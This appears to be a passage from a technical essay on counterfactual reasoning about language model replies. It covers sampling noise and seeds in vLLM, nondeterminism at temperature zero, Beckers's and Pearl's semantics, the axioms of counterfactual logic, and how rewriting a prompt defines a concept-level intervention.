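FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines, cannot handle separate seeds for separate requests, so vLLM avoids it for an entire batch (the group of requests that the server processes together) if any request in the batch has a seed. Another user's seed can therefore change the routine that picks your token. This does not change the token's probabilities, but it may change the answer to a counterfactual about that token.

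Gumbel-max may become more common because it is fast. *FlashSampling* (Ruiz, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which sampling took more than 10 per cent of generation time on one GPU and 20 to 38 per cent on several. The paper's program computes the logits in blocks, adds Gumbel noise immediately and keeps only the token with the highest total in each block. It then outputs the one with the highest total overall. In tests with vLLM, this cut the time per token by up to 10 per cent.

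Their program never computes the probabilities or stores the full list of logits. Nothing in its memory corresponds to the variable $D_i$ in Chatzi and colleagues' graph, so a literal description of the program would omit $D_i$. Omitting it doesn't affect a shared-noise counterfactual, but we saw that it can change the answer under Beckers's update rule.

### Is the Gumbel-max model a literal description?

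Beckers distinguishes two ways to interpret a language model. The literal interpretation includes the generator and the sampling routine, and therefore needs a deterministic causal model. The idealised interpretation treats each token as a true random draw from its distribution. Beckers argues that the Gumbel-based methods fit neither interpretation. They include the details of sampling, yet they assume that replacing a model's sampler does not produce a different model. They also put a layer of idealised noise between the generator and the token.

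The complaint about replacing the sampler is weak where the program already uses Gumbel-max. A vLLM operator who wants shared-noise counterfactuals often doesn't have to change anything. If each request has its own seed, sending a new prompt with the old seed reuses the same noise at every step of the reply. Beckers objects that the literal method is impossible in practice because a language model keeps no memory of its past computations, but a stored seed makes up for the missing memory.

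The idealised noise model differs from the actual machine. This doesn't matter when we replay a stored seed, but it can matter a lot when we infer the noise from a finished text, as Ravfogel and colleagues do. Suppose a 32-bit seed determines all the noise in a reply, so that there are about 4.3 billion possible noise sequences. If the reply had a probability of one in a trillion, we would expect about 0.004 of the other seeds to produce it too. The text therefore almost certainly identifies the seed, which determines a single counterfactual reply. Under the Gumbel-max model, which treats the noise values as independent, the same text leaves a distribution of counterfactual replies.

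So the Gumbel-max model describes how many programs choose a token, but it is only an approximation of where their noise comes from.

### Different answers at temperature zero

vLLM treats any temperature below 0.00001 as zero and ignores the sampler's noise. The reply should then depend only on the prompt, but on real servers it often varies.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, reports the best-known measurements. The lab's researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. After "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

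The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a program adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is too small to register. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the routines in a language model's normal forward pass do not depend on which GPU core finishes first. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time. The lab therefore rejects the common explanation that replies vary because GPU cores finish, and so add numbers, in an unpredictable order.

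The batch size varies with how many other people are using the server. When there are few requests, a GPU may split one long sum between several cores to keep them busy, whereas it may give each sum to a single core when there are many. This changes the order of the additions, which shifts the logits slightly, so a token that was just ahead can fall behind.

The researchers rewrote the routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen model, they took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies, compared with 26 seconds for standard vLLM. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on this work, for the serving program SGLang. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism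 in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs also change replies, and that the problem is worst for reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

The causal graph therefore lacks a parent. If $B_i$ stands for the batch at step $i$, the equation for the next-token distribution should be

$$D_i = f_D(S_{i-1}, B_i)$$

Beckers and Pearl agree about temperature zero because the reply is then a function of the prompt alone. On a busy server, the reply also depends on the traffic, so to find out what the server would have written for another prompt on the same occasion, we would have to recreate the traffic as well. We can also infer little from the split of 992 to 8 about the model's own probabilities for the two continuations, because the split mostly reflects how often the load on the server changed the outcome of a near tie.

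Rounding also limits how reliably replaying stored noise reproduces a reply at higher temperatures. Suppose each step is a choice between two tokens, and a change of batch moves 0.001 of probability from one to the other. With the same noise, the token changes once in 1,000 steps on average, so a 1,000-token reply would come out unchanged only 37 per cent of the time.

### The intended interpretation

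Beckers prefers the idealised interpretation because it is how people intend a language model to be understood. If a sampler uses the time of execution as its seed, we can run it on a Tuesday with one prompt and ask what the most likely reply to another would have been. On the literal interpretation, the answer could be completely different if we also supposed that it was Wednesday, or that the processor's clock or the generator's state was different. Beckers concludes that literal counterfactuals are useful only for one exact implementation.

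The literal interpretation can answer the example as stated, because if we suppose only that the prompt was different, it is still Tuesday. Similarly, in Pearl's coin game, a player who has just won would have lost with the other guess. The coin might have landed differently on another day, but nobody treats that as an objection to this claim.

However, it is hard to change only the prompt in a real system. A user who asked a longer question might press Enter a second later and get a different seed. In vLLM, requests without their own seeds draw noise from a shared generator, so the noise for one reply depends on how much the other requests have already used. If your prompt had led to a longer reply, the generator would have been left in a different state, which might have changed the next person's reply. Few people who ask what a model would have said about food mean to include these effects.

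Beckers also appeals to the standard way of defining what a probabilistic program means, which goes back to a 1981 paper by Dexter Kozen. In this approach, called denotational semantics, a program's meaning is the probability distribution over outputs that it assigns to each input. Random draws are basic operations, and how they are produced is irrelevant, so two programs with different random number generators have the same meaning if they give every input the same distribution.

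Programmers reason this way. Frank discusses a fault in which PyTorch reduced the generator's 632-word state to a single 32-bit word before producing exponential noise. A user noticed repeated results among tens of thousands of samples. Frank called this "a big problem", because the samples no longer followed the distribution the user had asked for. If the machine's behavior defined the distribution, this would not have been a fault.

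The comparison with programs is limited, though, because denotational semantics is meant to describe how often a program gives each output, not what a particular run would have done with another input. Two programs with the same distributions can differ in what a particular run would have done, so treating them as equivalent for counterfactuals assumes the conclusion.

The intended next-token distribution is somewhat idealised, because it is the one we would get from exact arithmetic. In a training experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, one program generated text and another trained on it. Both ran the same network, but neither performed exact arithmetic, and they assigned slightly different probabilities to the same tokens.

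### When the operator stores the noise

The strongest reply to Beckers starts from a run whose seed the operator has saved. The noise is then on record, just as the prompt is, so we can read it, change it and run the program again. Beckers requires the variables of a causal model to be realistic, meaning they must correspond to properties we understand and know to exist. A stored seed easily meets this requirement.

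Beckers's other requirement, causal completeness, covers even causes that affect only one variable, so it seems to require including the seed. Beckers concedes that a causally complete model may be very hard to find in practice, but says we can establish completeness for an important class of systems, those we have built ourselves, including computer programs. In a computer program, though, we can point to the pseudo-random number that decided the token. Beckers acknowledges the pseudo-random generator and says that people usually ignore it as an implementation detail. The model without noise is therefore complete only for an idealised program that leaves this detail out.

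Beckers's own update rule gives the shared-noise answer if we add the random number, $R_i$, to the graph. $R_i$ has no parents that could change when we change the prompt, so the rule keeps its actual value. The new token then follows from the new distribution and the old number. This would be true even if $R_i$ came from a quantum device and nothing had determined it in advance, as long as the machine produces a number that the prompt doesn't affect and then uses it to pick the token.

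The two camps can therefore agree on the rules of counterfactual reasoning and still disagree about whether the random number belongs in the graph. Leaving it out is reasonable for questions about the language model in general, such as whether mentioning the sea tends to lead to "blue", because a different sampler would serve equally well. In a logged run, however, the stored number was one of the causes of the output, so I see no good reason to discard it when asking, for example, whether a particular customer would have got a refund if a sentence had been missing.

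### Pearl, Dawid and hidden determinism

This is a small case of an older dispute. Pearl assumes that any probabilistic causal model can become deterministic if we add enough variables, so randomness reflects only our ignorance. The statistician Philip Dawid objected in 2000 that science gives us no reason to believe this in general, and that counterfactuals have no meaning where the assumption is false.

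The added variables are response variables, whose values are lookup tables that list an outcome for every setting of the parents. Beckers points out that Pearl describes a response variable as standing for either the identity of a unit, such as a patient's name, or the characteristics that determine how the patient responds. Only the characteristics would explain the response, provided they exist, because a name is just a label.

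Beckers argues that they need not exist, even in a deterministic world. In a small version of the argument, $U$ is a fundamental quantity that can be 1, 2 or 3, where "fundamental" means that none of these values divides into finer ones. $Y$ always equals $U$. If we describe the same system with a coarser variable $Z$, which is 1 if $U$ is 1 and 0 otherwise, the model is probabilistic, because $Y$ may be 2 or 3 when $Z$ is 0.

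To make it deterministic again, we need another variable $W$ with at least two values to distinguish 2 from 3. Beckers requires every combination of values to be possible, because otherwise we could not intervene on the variables separately. So both values of $W$ must be possible when $Z = 1$. But $Z = 1$ only when $U = 1$, so $U = 1$ would have to divide into two cases, which contradicts the assumption that it cannot be divided. We can't use $U$ itself as $W$ either, because $U = 2$ can never occur with $Z = 1$.

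Beckers answers the objection that $Z$ was a poor choice of variable by saying that nobody has a rule for choosing good variables that does not already assume determinism. One could also deny that any fundamental level exists, but it would be odd for the meaning of everyday counterfactuals to depend on whether one does. Beckers adds that nobody has decided how concepts such as "civil war" or "inflation" relate to microscopic facts, so there may be no hidden deterministic model to find.

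I find this persuasive against Pearl's general assumption, but it does not help much with ordinary samplers, because they have a realistic deterministic model. The generator's state is a real property of the machine, we can set it separately from the prompt, and engineers know exactly how it leads to a token. For language models, the case for leaving out the noise therefore has to rest on the intended interpretation.

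### One spin or two?

When no realistic response variable exists, Beckers treats the entries in the lookup table, one for each possible text, as independent. Statisticians call these entries potential outcomes. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland also treated them as independent in their reply to Dawid's criticism.

Beckers also cites a 2025 example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil about Russian roulette. One gun has six chambers and another has seven, and each holds one bullet. Suppose somebody spins and fires the six-chamber gun and dies. If the outcomes for the two guns are independent, the probability that they would have survived with the seven-chamber gun is 6/7. But if the outcomes overlap as much as possible, everyone who would die with the seven-chamber gun would also die with the six-chamber one, and the probability is only 1/7. For each gun, both assumptions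 predict the same death rate.

Independence is natural here because the guns have separate cylinders. A sampler with a stored seed is more like a single spin used for both guns.

We cannot determine from output data which causal model describes a language model. Suppose two programs each return "Heads" or "Tails" with probability one half for either of two prompts. One program uses the same random number whichever prompt it receives. The other computes its seed from the text, so each prompt effectively gets its own number.

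| Reply to first prompt, reply to second prompt | Same number | Separate numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Heads | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Heads, Tails | 0 | 0.25 |
| Tails, Heads | 0 | 0.25 |
| Tails, Tails | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the first prompt gave "Heads", the second would certainly have given "Heads" in one program, but only half the time in the other. But each run uses only one of the prompts and reveals only its reply, which is "Heads" half the time under either program. As long as each run has fresh noise, a record of $n$ runs has probability $0.5^n$ under both programs, so no number of runs would favour one over the other, even if we chose the prompts ourselves.

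Someone who controls the seed can find out in minutes whether the program uses the same number for both prompts by running both with each of 20 seeds. If it does, all 20 pairs of outputs will match. If it uses separate numbers, the chance of 20 matches is about one in a million. Beckers could accept the result and still say that the original question didn't specify the same seed.

The AMD routine in vLLM is an exception, because it gives every request in a batch the same noise. If two people sent the two prompts at the same moment, their replies would always match, and anyone could see the connection from the outputs alone. A causal model of both conversations would have to include the noise, because the replies would be dependent even given the prompts, and the Markov factorisation would fail without it. It would also be unwise to estimate a counterfactual on such a server by sending the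 new prompt 400 times at once, because if the server handled all the requests in one batch, the replies could be copies of a single draw.

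## Which rules of counterfactual logic changes of prompt obey

We can't determine from output data whether a sampler would have used the same random number for a different prompt. But philosophers and computer scientists have proposed rules that statements about what would have happened should obey, so we can check which rules hold under each interpretation of a counterfactual prompt.

### Closest worlds

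The best-known account of counterfactuals, from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973), uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. "If the prompt had been the food question, the model would have written 'Pizza'" is true if the model writes "Pizza" in the worlds most similar to ours where the prompt is the food question. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern, 2011) explains that Stalnaker in effect assumes there is always a single closest world. Lewis allows ties, in which case the counterfactual is true only if the model writes "Pizza" in every tied world. In both versions, the actual world is closer to itself than any other world is.

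Suppose someone asked for the model's favourite colour and it wrote "Blue". Four readings of "if the prompt had been the food question" differ in which worlds they consider:

- At temperature zero, the food question has only one possible reply, so there is one world.
- With shared noise that we know, we keep the recorded noise, which again leaves one world.
- In the nondeterministic model, every reply that the food question can produce occurs in one of the tied worlds.
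- A plain re-run allows the same replies to the food question as the nondeterministic model. But it also draws a new reply if we suppose that the prompt was the colour question, as it really was.

The last reading therefore breaks with Stalnaker and Lewis, because it considers other worlds even when the supposition is true in the actual one.

### Seven rules

In 1998, Galles and Pearl proposed axioms for counterfactuals in structural causal models. Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000) proved that a similar list is complete for models without loops, meaning that every formula true in all such models follows from it.

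$\mathrm{would}_x(\varphi)$ means that if $X$ had been set to $x$, $\varphi$ would have been true, and $\mathrm{might}_x(\varphi)$ means that $\varphi$ might have been true in that case. We define $\mathrm{might}_x(\varphi)$ as $\neg\,\mathrm{would}_x(\neg\varphi)$. In the examples, the model answers the food question with two words, such as "Pizza obviously".

- *Effectiveness.* A variable has the value we set it to: $\mathrm{would}_x(X = x)$. If the prompt had been the food question, the prompt would have been the food question.
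- *Composition.* Setting a second variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing: $\mathrm{would}_x(W = w \wedge \varphi) \Rightarrow \mathrm{would}_{x,w}(\varphi)$. If the food question would have led to "Pizza obviously", then the food question with "Pizza" forced as the first word would also have led to "obviously".
- *Reversibility.* If setting either of two variables would produce the value of the other, they would have had those values without being set: $\mathrm{would}_{x,w}(Y = y) \wedge \mathrm{would}_{x,y}(W = w) \Rightarrow \mathrm{would}_x(Y = y)$. Suppose that, on the food question, forcing "Pizza" would lead to "obviously" and forcing "obviously" as the second word would leave "Pizza" as the first. Then the second word would have been "obviously" anyway.
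- *Definiteness.* Every variable would have had some value: $\mathrm{would}_x\big(\bigvee_y Y = y\big)$. The first token of the reply to the food question would have been one of the tokens in the vocabulary.
- *Uniqueness.* Whatever might have happened would have happened: $\mathrm{might}_x(\varphi) \Rightarrow \mathrm{would}_x(\varphi)$. If the model might have written "Pizza", it would have.
- *Conditional excluded middle.* Either a thing would have happened or it would not have: $\mathrm{would}_x(\varphi) \vee \mathrm{would}_x(\neg\varphi)$. Either the model would have written "Pizza" or it would have written something else.
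- *Consistency.* Supposing what is already true changes nothing: $(X = x \wedge \varphi) \Rightarrow \mathrm{would}_x(\varphi)$. If the prompt was the colour question and the model wrote "Blue", then it would have written "Blue" if the prompt had been the colour question.

Uniqueness and conditional excluded middle are the same rule in different forms. "If $\mathrm{might}_x(\varphi)$, then $\mathrm{would}_x(\varphi)$" means that either $\mathrm{might}_x(\varphi)$ is false or $\mathrm{would}_x(\varphi)$ is true. Since $\mathrm{might}_x(\varphi)$ is false exactly when $\mathrm{would}_x(\neg\varphi)$ is true, this means that either $\mathrm{would}_x(\neg\varphi)$ or $\mathrm{would}_x(\varphi)$ is true. Consistency is composition applied to the actual run, with no other change made first.

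The name "uniqueness" can be confusing because Halpern once gave it to a different axiom, and Galles and Pearl adopted that usage. Under that axiom, a variable simply can't have two values at once, so the first word of a reply can't be both "Pizza" and "Pasta". Halpern later noted that the axiom has nothing to do with uniqueness.

Definiteness also has a stronger version for deterministic models, $\bigvee_y \mathrm{would}_x(Y = y)$, which puts the "or" outside the counterfactual. For example, "either the model would have written 'Blue', or it would have written 'Red'" is a stronger claim than "the model would have written 'Blue' or 'Red'". Inferring the stronger claim from the weaker one requires conditional excluded middle.

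### Testing the rules

The table shows which rules hold on each reading, with the last two columns at a temperature above zero.

| Rule | Temperature zero | Shared noise, known | Nondeterministic model | Plain re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Composition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only between fresh runs |
| Reversibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Definiteness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
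| Uniqueness and conditional excluded middle | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two columns follow from Halpern's theorem, because both readings use a deterministic model without loops. At temperature zero, treating the model as deterministic assumes that the server's batch stays the same, since a different batch can change the reply. Beckers accepts Pearl's method for deterministic models whose noise variables are realistic, so these columns should not be controversial.

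For the third column, Beckers proves in *Nondeterministic Causal Models* that all the rules hold except uniqueness and, with it, conditional excluded middle. Suppose someone asked the food question, and the colour question would produce "Blue" with probability 0.6 and "Red" with probability 0.4. If the prompt had been the colour question, the language model might have written "Blue" and it might have written "Red". By uniqueness, it would have written both, which is impossible. In this causal model, "it would have written 'Blue'" and "it would have written 'Red'" are both false, though the language model would certainly have written one or the other.

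A plain re-run violates uniqueness for the same reason. It also violates consistency, because a model that answered "Blue" to the colour question can answer "Red" when run again with the same prompt.

For re-runs, composition holds when the premise and the conclusion both describe fresh runs, but it can fail when the premise describes the actual run. If every fresh run on the food question begins with "Pizza", forcing "Pizza" doesn't change which continuations are possible. But if the model actually wrote "Blue sea", a new run with "Blue" forced might continue with "sky".

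Reversibility holds in every column because a later token can't affect an earlier one. If the first word is "Pizza" when we force the second to be "obviously", the first word would still be "Pizza" without the forcing. If "Pizza" also leads to "obviously", the second word would be "obviously" without the forcing too.

Closest worlds alone do not guarantee reversibility. Halpern shows this with an example, restated here in terms of prompts. Consider three facts: the prompt is the food question, the first word is "Pizza", and the second word is "obviously". All three are false in the actual world. Suppose the closest other world is one where only the first fact is true, the next closest is one where all three are true, and every other combination is further away. If we then set the prompt to the food question, forcing either word gives us both, but forcing neither gives us neither. In a language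 model, this would require the second word to influence the first.

Galles and Pearl concluded that causal models without loops add no restrictions to Lewis's closest-world account of counterfactuals. Halpern found a flaw in their argument but proved a version of the claim. If closest-world models must also respect an order in which later variables never affect earlier ones, the same formulas hold in them as in causal models without loops. This result covers only suppositions that give variables definite values. "If the prompt had been about food or music" has no obvious meaning in a causal model, because an intervention has to supply one particular text.

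### When both "might" statements are true

Beckers argues against uniqueness with the example of a patient who went untreated and did not recover. The treatment works for some people and fails for others. In a deterministic model, the value of the noise determines whether this patient would have recovered with treatment. In a nondeterministic model, we can say that with treatment the patient might have recovered and might not have. According to Beckers, Lewis's main objection to uniqueness was that it leads to conditional excluded middle.

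In the toy model with the die, if we don't know the throw, the shared-noise probability that a "No" to the first prompt would have been a "Yes" to the second is one half. Each throw that could have produced the "No" also determines the other reply, so one of the two "would" statements is true even though we can't tell which. If someone later finds a record of the throw, the probability becomes 0 or 1. Under the nondeterministic model, the probability of "Yes" is two thirds, and no such record could make it 0 or 1 because nothing in the model determines the other reply.

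So whether we should accept conditional excluded middle for a language model depends on whether the random number belongs in the causal graph. If an operator stored the seed, "the model would have refused" can be plainly true or false. If the question is about the idealised model, we can usually say only that it might have refused, and how probable a refusal was.

### Is a re-run a counterfactual?

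Suppose that Alice tosses a coin and it lands heads. Because both things happened, consistency implies that if Alice had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads. Barbero disagrees in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, where supposing that Alice tossed the coin means tossing it again, so it might have landed tails.

One of Barbero's reasons is that an intervention causes the toss from outside, whereas the actual toss had natural causes, so the two situations differ even if every variable has the same value. Another is that we usually treat a mechanism's future behaviour as a good guide to its counterfactual behaviour.

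Suppose the Swiss government tosses a coin to decide whether to declare war on Luxembourg, and the coin comes up for peace. Consistency then implies that if the government had tossed the coin, there would have been peace. Barbero warns that anyone who based policy on such statements would conclude that tossing coins is a good way to run foreign relations.

Beckers replies that what would happen if Alice tossed the coin again is a prediction about a future toss, not a counterfactual about this one. Causal inference researchers regard consistency as fundamental, and Beckers considers satisfying this rule an advantage of a semantics. Barbero also reports Beckers's further reply that counterfactuals concern the past, so it may just be luck that they are good predictions in deterministic models.

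The Swiss example does not require us to give up consistency. Beckers's framework can also evaluate a statement without specifying what actually happened, and a toss might then lead to war. The mistake is to use a statement about the last toss to decide whether to hold another. But Barbero has identified a mistake that is easy to make with language models. Someone who tries a prompt once and gets a correct answer can truthfully say that the model would have answered correctly if given that prompt, but they have learned very little about how often the prompt works.

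In Barbero's semantics, values that are not downstream of the change stay as they were instead of being re-run. In one of Barbero's examples, Bob tosses a coin on one planet while Alice stands still on another. If we suppose that Alice had jumped, the result of Bob's toss should stay the same.

Applied to a reply of three words, setting the second word to the value it already had keeps the first word and redraws the third. This is what a chat program does when someone keeps the text up to a certain point and asks it to regenerate the rest. Barbero's logic therefore rejects both consistency and composition in its "would" form. It keeps a weaker form of composition:

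$$\mathrm{might}_x(W = w \wedge \varphi) \Rightarrow \mathrm{might}_{x,w}(\varphi)$$

If the model might have written "Blue sea", then "sea" might have followed if "Blue" had been forced.

Barbero suggests that there may be both a philosophical and a practical notion of counterfactual, and that Beckers's is closer to Lewis's. Consistency seems hard to give up for a question about one conversation. If a chatbot gave a customer the wrong price, it is odd to say that the chatbot might have given the right one if the customer had typed exactly what they typed. A second run that gives the right price shows that the model is unreliable, but doesn't change what it would have said on that occasion.

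In the paper on language models, Beckers avoids this clash by defining the simple semantics only for prompts that differ from the original. For the original prompt, the answer is the reply the model gave.

### What a change of prompt leaves untested

If we can set only the prompt, and we treat the reply as a single variable, most of the rules impose almost no constraint. Effectiveness and definiteness are trivial. To apply composition after changing the prompt, we need to set a second variable, but the only one left is the reply, and setting it leaves nothing to predict. Reversibility needs two variables besides the prompt, or else it reduces to consistency. Consistency applies only to the original prompt, so for a different prompt, uniqueness is the only substantial requirement.

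Any lookup table that lists one reply for each prompt satisfies all seven rules, as long as it lists the actual reply for the actual prompt. One such table gives "Blue" for every other prompt, and another gives "Red".

The rules therefore can't help us choose between Gumbel noise and inverse-transform sampling. Both determine one reply per prompt once we know the noise, though the two methods may give different replies. Counterfactual stability, the reason for choosing Gumbel noise, is an assumption made in addition to the axioms.

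### Setting a token to the value it would have had

Composition becomes a real test once we can also set parts of the reply. Let us add a second word to the toy model and replace the die with inverse-transform sampling, using a separate random number for each word. The number has to be below the threshold in the table to produce the first option:

| Text so far | First option | Threshold | Second option |
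|---|---|---|---|
| "Is blue your favourite colour?" | "Yes" | 1/3 | "No" |
| "Do you like blue?" | "Yes" | 2/3 | "No" |
| Either prompt, then "Yes" | "always" | 0.6 | "mostly" |
| Either prompt, then "No" | "never" | 0.5 | "sorry" |

Given the first prompt and the random numbers 0.5 and 0.8, the model wrote "No sorry". With the same numbers, the second prompt would have produced "Yes mostly".

Suppose the prompt had been the second one and we had also set the first word to "Yes", which it would have been anyway. The intervention removes the equation for the first word, so 0.5 no longer has any effect. The second word still uses 0.8 and is still "mostly", as composition requires.

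A replay program could easily get this wrong by inserting "Yes" without using up a random number. It would then pick the second word with 0.5 and write "always". The programmer can check the program by forcing a token it would have chosen anyway and seeing whether the rest of the text stays the same.

In the nondeterministic model, the second prompt leads to "Yes mostly" with probability 2/3 × 0.4, or about 0.27. Forcing "Yes" raises this to 0.4. Composition still holds, because it applies only to what the model would have written, and "Yes" is only something it might have written. If "Yes" had been certain, the probability would have been 0.4 with or without the forcing.

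We can also keep the original prompt and set the first word to "No", which it already was. The second word is then certain to be "sorry" under both shared noise and the nondeterministic model. Under Barbero's semantics, the second word is drawn again and is "never" half the time.

The same test works inside the network. If we overwrite a head's output with the value it already has on the current prompt, the logits should not change, apart from rounding. Activation patching instead puts a state from a second prompt into a run on the first. Composition does not imply that this will reproduce the second prompt's output, because the rule requires us to change the prompt as well.

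### Conditioning on a token and setting it

Suppose we want to know how a model continues a reply that begins with "Blue". We could condition on "Blue" by collecting many replies and keeping the ones that begin with it, or we could set the first token to "Blue" by forcing the model to begin with it. Both methods give the same distribution over replies when the fixed token is the first one, but usually not when it comes later in the reply.

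To see why, take a prompt $x$ and a reply $t_1, \dots, t_n$, and let $t_{<j}$ stand for the tokens before $t_j$. If we set the token at position $i$, we drop its factor from the Markov factorisation:

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid x, do(T_i = t_i)) = \prod_{j \neq i} P(t_j \mid x, t_{<j})$$

If we condition on the token, we keep its factor and divide by its overall probability:

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid x, T_i = t_i) = \frac{\prod_{j} P(t_j \mid x, t_{<j})}{P(t_i \mid x)}$$

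Dividing the second expression by the first leaves

$$\frac{P(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})}{P(t_i \mid x)}$$

The two distributions are the same exactly when this ratio is 1 for every earlier text the model could have written, meaning that the token is equally likely whatever came before it in the reply. For the first token, the ratio is always 1 because the reply has no earlier text.

An example for the second token is a model that begins with "Blue" with probability 0.4 and "Green" with probability 0.6. The second word is "sea" with probability 1 after "Blue" and 0.3 after "Green". The third word is "calm" with probability 0.9 after "Blue sea" and 0.2 after "Green sea".

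The overall probability that the second word is "sea" is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.58. Among replies whose second word is "sea", the first word is therefore "Blue" with probability 0.4/0.58, or about 0.69, and "calm" comes next with probability 0.68. If we instead force the second word to be "sea", the first word is still "Blue" with probability 0.4, and "calm" comes next with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.48.

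A counterfactual about a particular reply can give a third answer. Suppose the model wrote "Green sky", and we ask what would have followed if the second word had been "sea". The first word stays "Green", so in the nondeterministic model "calm" follows with probability 0.2. If the actual and counterfactual replies share the same noise and we know it, that probability is either 0 or 1.

If we fix a token and all the text before it, conditioning on the token and setting it again give the same distribution for what comes next. A developer who writes the opening words of a reply will therefore get continuations with the same frequencies as someone who searches a large log for replies to that prompt that begin with those words.

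This does not work for an answer after a chain of reasoning. If we select transcripts where the answer is "B", we also select reasoning that favours "B", but if we overwrite the answer with "B", some of the reasoning will still favour "A", and any explanation the model writes afterwards may have to address the contradiction. We can also force an answer that the sampler would never produce, but we can't condition on one because no transcripts contain it.

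All of this assumes that the noise is independent between steps. If a faulty sampler used the same random number for two tosses, then whenever it sampled "Heads" first, it would sample "Heads" again. If we instead forced the first token to be "Heads", the random number could still take any value, so the second token would be "Tails" half the time.

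## What a change of prompt changes

The rules of counterfactual logic assume that "if the prompt had been $x$" picks out one definite change, which it does when $x$ is a string of tokens. But people often ask about less definite changes, such as what the model would have output if the same job application had come from a woman, and then somebody has to decide which words to change.

### Replacing one string with another

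A change of prompt is a cleaner intervention than most outside computing. A patient who takes up exercise may also start to eat differently, and "exercise" could mean walking or weightlifting. A prompt, by contrast, reaches the network as a list of integers, one per token, and Beckers makes the prompt the only root of the causal graph. We can replace one list with another exactly and repeat the change as often as we like.

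This is true of the whole list of tokens that the network receives, but users usually control only part of it. A comparison is still valid if a hidden system prompt stays the same, though the result then applies only to the product that uses that prompt. If the system prompt contains the date or notes from the user's earlier chats, two runs may differ in more than the user's question.

Text left over from earlier in a conversation can greatly affect a model's answer. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked models to rewrite school maths problems so that their own answer would change to a target number. When Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) received its rewritten problems in a fresh conversation, it never gave the target number. With the earlier exchange still in the prompt, it did so for 86 per cent of them.

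The template that wraps a message in special tokens may also change the text. Some templates strip spaces from the start and end of a message, so adding a final space does not change the model's input. Others insert a default system prompt if the developer doesn't provide one.

Tokenisation can change a prompt without changing its text. Suppose a vocabulary has tokens for "blueberry", "blue" and "berry". If the model writes "blueberry" as two tokens and a program saves the reply as text and feeds it back, the software may encode the word as one token, so the network receives a different prompt.

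Adding a word such as "please" also shifts the position of every later token. In GPT-2, which adds a vector for each position, this changes those tokens' embeddings. The shift is part of what adding the word does, so the counterfactual is still well defined. But before attributing the result to the meaning of "please", we should try replacing it with other words that have the same number of tokens.

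### Changing a concept

Suppose a model rejects a job application from a man, and we ask what it would have done if he had been a woman. We could change "Mr" to "Ms", change the first name, or add the sentence "I am a woman." But a new first name may also suggest a different age or ethnicity, and the added sentence draws unusual attention to the applicant's sex.

We can make the question precise by choosing a rule for rewriting. Let $r(x^* \mid x, c)$ be the probability that the rule turns prompt $x$ into $x^*$ when we want the concept $C$ to have the value $c$. If we run the model afresh on the new prompt, the probability of a reply $y$ is

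$$P_r(y \mid x, do(C=c)) = \sum_{x^*} r(x^* \mid x, c)\,P(y \mid x^*)$$

Each $P(y \mid x^*)$ on the right is an ordinary output probability for one string, but the total depends on $r$. If the probability of an interview invitation is 0.6 after changing the applicant's title and 0.5 after changing the first name, neither figure is *the* effect of being a woman.

Changing one word in a prompt can require changing others to keep it grammatical. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, changed the gender of Spanish nouns. To make "el programador talentoso" (the talented programmer) feminine, they also had to change the article and the adjective. They left the rest of each sentence alone, so a sentence about a woman who gave birth to six babies became one about a man who did. A model's response to that sentence may reflect its oddity more than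 the change of gender.

Changing a fact raises the same problem. In *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, Chaturvedi, Bhar and colleagues (2024) altered stories so that the answer to a question was no longer true. Inserting a negation was enough in only about 10 per cent of cases. For example, they split one sentence into two to make a white kitten named Cotton not white.

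Researchers now often give a language model the rule and have it do the rewriting. A prompt in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) specifies that changing the gender of "a gay man" gives "a gay woman", and changing his sexual orientation gives "a straight man". This separates gender from sexual orientation, but "a lesbian" would be an equally natural description of the woman, and a model might respond to it differently.

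The rewriting model may also make unrequested changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score language models' replies, often during training. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so removing the initial vowel seemed to raise the score.

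Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice. When GPT-4o rewrote that review again so that it began with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect, because GPT-4o had corrected the spelling in both. Reber and colleagues prove that the method is right on average if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the concept's. The method doesn't determine what the concept means, however, and they point out that asking for a "more helpful" reply and asking for one with additional relevant information are different interventions.

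### Changing gender, race and age

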